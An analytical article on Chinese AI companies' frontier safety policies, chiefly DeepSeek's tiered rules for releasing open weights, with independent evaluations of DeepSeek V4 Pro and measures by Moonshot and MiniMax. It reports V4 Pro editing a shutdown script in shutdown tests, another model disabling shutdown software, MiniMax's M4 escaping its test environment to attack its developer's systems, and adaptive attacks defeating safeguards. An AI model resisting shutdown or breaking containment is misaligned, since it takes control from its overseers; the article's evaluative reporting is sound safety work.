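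ChinaTechNews adds that the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. With each future release, DeepSeek must also publish a statement of the risks it evaluated and why it released the model.

#### A model that is L1 in biology and L3 in hacking

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). It relies more on expert judgement than on fixed numbers, so a real decision would be less clear-cut than numerical scores might suggest.

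| Test | Best open model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | 75 | 55 | L1 |
| Hacking | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |

Reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest conditions, so DeepSeek would have to show that this model was safely below the red line for cyberattacks before publishing it. If biology were the only concern, an ordinary assessment would be enough, but the weights are a single file, so the company can't publish the model's knowledge of biology without its hacking skills.

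If it couldn't, it might offer the model only on its own servers, where it can filter requests and block customers. It could also delay the release, choose a different version, or remove some of the hacking ability and test again.

The new model averages 63.5 across the two tests, between the open model's 55 and the closed model's 72.5, so it would have been rated L2 on an overall score, which would have hidden the problem.

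#### When rivals change the tier

Now suppose an American company launches a hosted model that scores 80 on the hacking test, and DeepSeek's model drops to L2 for hacking as a result. A month later, another Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, and DeepSeek's model drops to L1. DeepSeek no longer needs the committee's approval to publish its model, even though the model is as good at hacking as before. The top-ten test in the export draft has the same weakness.

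A reasonable argument for this design is that publishing a slightly weaker hacking model gives criminals little if they can already download a better one. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. If every developer used DeepSeek's tiers, one company's careless release would make it easier for all the others to publish.

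The red lines stay the same whatever competitors release, but DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only for models in tiers L2 and L3. If the best open model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek could still be L1 and would not need that analysis. The ordinary assessment might still stop its release.

Losing access to foreign models, as happened with two of Anthropic's in June, could instead lead DeepSeek to reach L3 sooner. If it can't test the best American models, it might compare its own with weaker ones.

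### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI tested the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and compared it with the April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work but agreed the fee in advance and could not change or block the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

The result that got the most attention came from shutdown tests, in which a model typically works through a task on a computer, learns that a script will soon shut it down, and has a chance to edit the script. V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them.

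Those percentages don't predict how often V4 Pro would do this in ordinary use, where the rate could be higher or lower. Concordia AI noticed that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, so it might have behaved better than usual or treated the script as a puzzle to solve. Editing a script is also much easier than escaping from an operator who can switch off the server. The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period.

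A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had found similar behaviour a month earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group found DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. Because two groups had similar findings, the behaviour is less likely to have been a quirk of one test.

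The results on misuse matter more for open release. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but downloaded copies of the model don't have the filters' protection. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's safeguards "brittle".

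Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, so it could not retrain the weights to remove the safeguards, as an attacker could. The evaluation therefore probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do with the downloaded model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the evaluation, call testing with such retraining a necessary step for open release. The evaluation came out about three months after the August version of the model, too late to affect that release.

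V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. Under DeepSeek's new policy, it would apparently be rated L1 in every area despite the shutdown result, because the tiers are based on comparing models' capabilities, while the shutdown test measures how a model tends to behave. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment is supposed to cover such tendencies, but outsiders don't know what result would make a model fail.

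An L1 model can still be harmful. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests, and could help someone work out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

### What Moonshot and MiniMax held back

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing it. The company left cyberattack material out of the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so leaving the material out removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

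Good evidence supports keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models that never saw such material resisted retraining far better than models that had learned it and then been taught to refuse. By contrast, retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone attempts to make it forget something.

Filtering has limits, though, because users can give the model the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. It probably also works less well for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. That would explain why K3.1 Pro still scored 81%.

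Moonshot published the full weights in November. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the Party newspaper People's Daily celebrated the release of what it called the world's largest open-source model. It did not mention the missing material or credit Moonshot for accepting a lower score on a test that customers might notice.

In tests and training, MiniMax's M4 model broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It also combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited number of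 Chinese research institutions.

This resembles Chen Bing's proposal to share sensitive technology within a controlled group, though there is no evidence that MiniMax got the idea from him. The arrangement also isn't purely a safety measure, because foreign software companies have as much need as Chinese ones to fix the flaws M4 can find, but MiniMax is offering the full capabilities only in China.

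The companies' safeguards differ most in what happens to them after a download.

| Developer and model | Safeguard | Does it still help once people have the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Left cyberattack material out of training | Yes, though users can supply some of what is missing |
| MiniMax, M4 | Restricted some capabilities in the public version | Yes if the weights lack them, much less if the model was only taught to refuse |
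| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Released access in stages | Only through the preparations that defenders made first |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Had two outside firms test it before release | Only if Tencent changed the model as a result |

Ma's article in the state-run Global Times doesn't explain how MiniMax restricted M4, which is what an outsider would most need to know to judge whether the restriction will last.

### Did DeepSeek take its categories from Europe?

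DeepSeek's four risk areas are almost the same as those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always consider cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out. DeepSeek also uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", although it notes that people also call these frontier risks.

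DeepSeek has a practical reason to pay attention to European rules. The EU requires developers to test models that pose systemic risk and to report serious incidents, even if they publish the models openly and for free. Companies could also copy a sample policy, based mainly on the EU code, that the American evaluation group METR (2025) published in August 2025.

DeepSeek's list of risks is closer to the Chinese framework than to the European code, because it omits radiological and nuclear risks, as version 2.0 of the framework does. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to version 2.0's red lines. The site wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing, so its other details may be unreliable, but other evidence also connects the policy to Concordia AI.

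刘 lists four reasons why DeepSeek supports open weights: academic research, economic innovation, transparency and stronger defences across society. The November companion framework lists the same four benefits in the same order, but adds local control of data before the last. In both documents, the main question is which channel to use for releasing a model, not simply whether to release it.

These are better signs of influence than anything in the export draft, because the sequence and framing are more distinctive than the idea of tiers. They don't prove that Concordia AI persuaded DeepSeek to do something it would otherwise have refused. The two were working together when both documents were probably being developed, so some of the ideas may have come from DeepSeek.

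European ideas could also have reached DeepSeek through the Chinese framework. The framework's first version came out in the same month as the final EU code, and both groups of drafters had access to the same international research. DeepSeek most likely took its vocabulary from Europe, directly or indirectly, and more of its method from researchers in China.

Companies that sign the EU code have to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). DeepSeek's tiers, by contrast, depend on its competitors, and it judges the distance to a red line without fixed numbers, which an EU official might not accept as a measurable threshold.

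### Would DeepSeek keep its promise?

刘 doubts that companies will enforce their own safety rules when those rules conflict with commercial interests. Earlier promises give this doubt some support. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai (then Zhipu) and other companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published such policies, none from mainland China. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI appeared 21 months after the deadline. It gives advice to all developers of frontier open models but does not commit Z.ai to follow it.

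Chinese companies have also signed safety commitments at home. A newer version of these commitments calls on them to "strengthen the assessment of risks" from abuse of AI in frontier fields, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. A company could claim to have done this after running almost any test. DeepSeek's promise is more specific because it gives conditions for publishing particular kinds of model.

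DeepSeek's assessments are still hard to check because the company chooses the tests, places the model in a tier and appoints the committee, whose members include people from the teams that build and sell its products. It has not committed to publishing its full analysis of how far an L3 model is from the red lines. The statement it must publish with each model will help, because outside testers can download the weights and see whether they get the same results. But if they find a serious error, DeepSeek can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

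Commercial pressure could also push DeepSeek towards caution. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed to sell access to them, and DeepSeek could earn money the same way from a model it judged too dangerous to publish. If it kept an L3 model on its own servers, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety or revenue. Delaying the hosted version too would be much better evidence of concern about safety, since the company would lose money by waiting.

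Companies sometimes accept such delays. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. DeepSeek had reasons beyond safety to publish a policy. Officials were already writing export controls, and TC260 had made preventing loss of control one of the principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). A company that can point to its own rules has a better argument against stricter government rules.

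The policy will matter most when DeepSeek has an L3 model ready and a competitor is about to publish one just as capable. The ethics committee could refuse to release the model, and DeepSeek would lose users to the competitor. Waiting for the competitor to publish first wouldn't lower the tier of DeepSeek's model, because the model would still match the leading closed ones. DeepSeek could publish the weights only if it showed that the model was safely below the red lines, and its own committee would decide whether the evidence was good enough.
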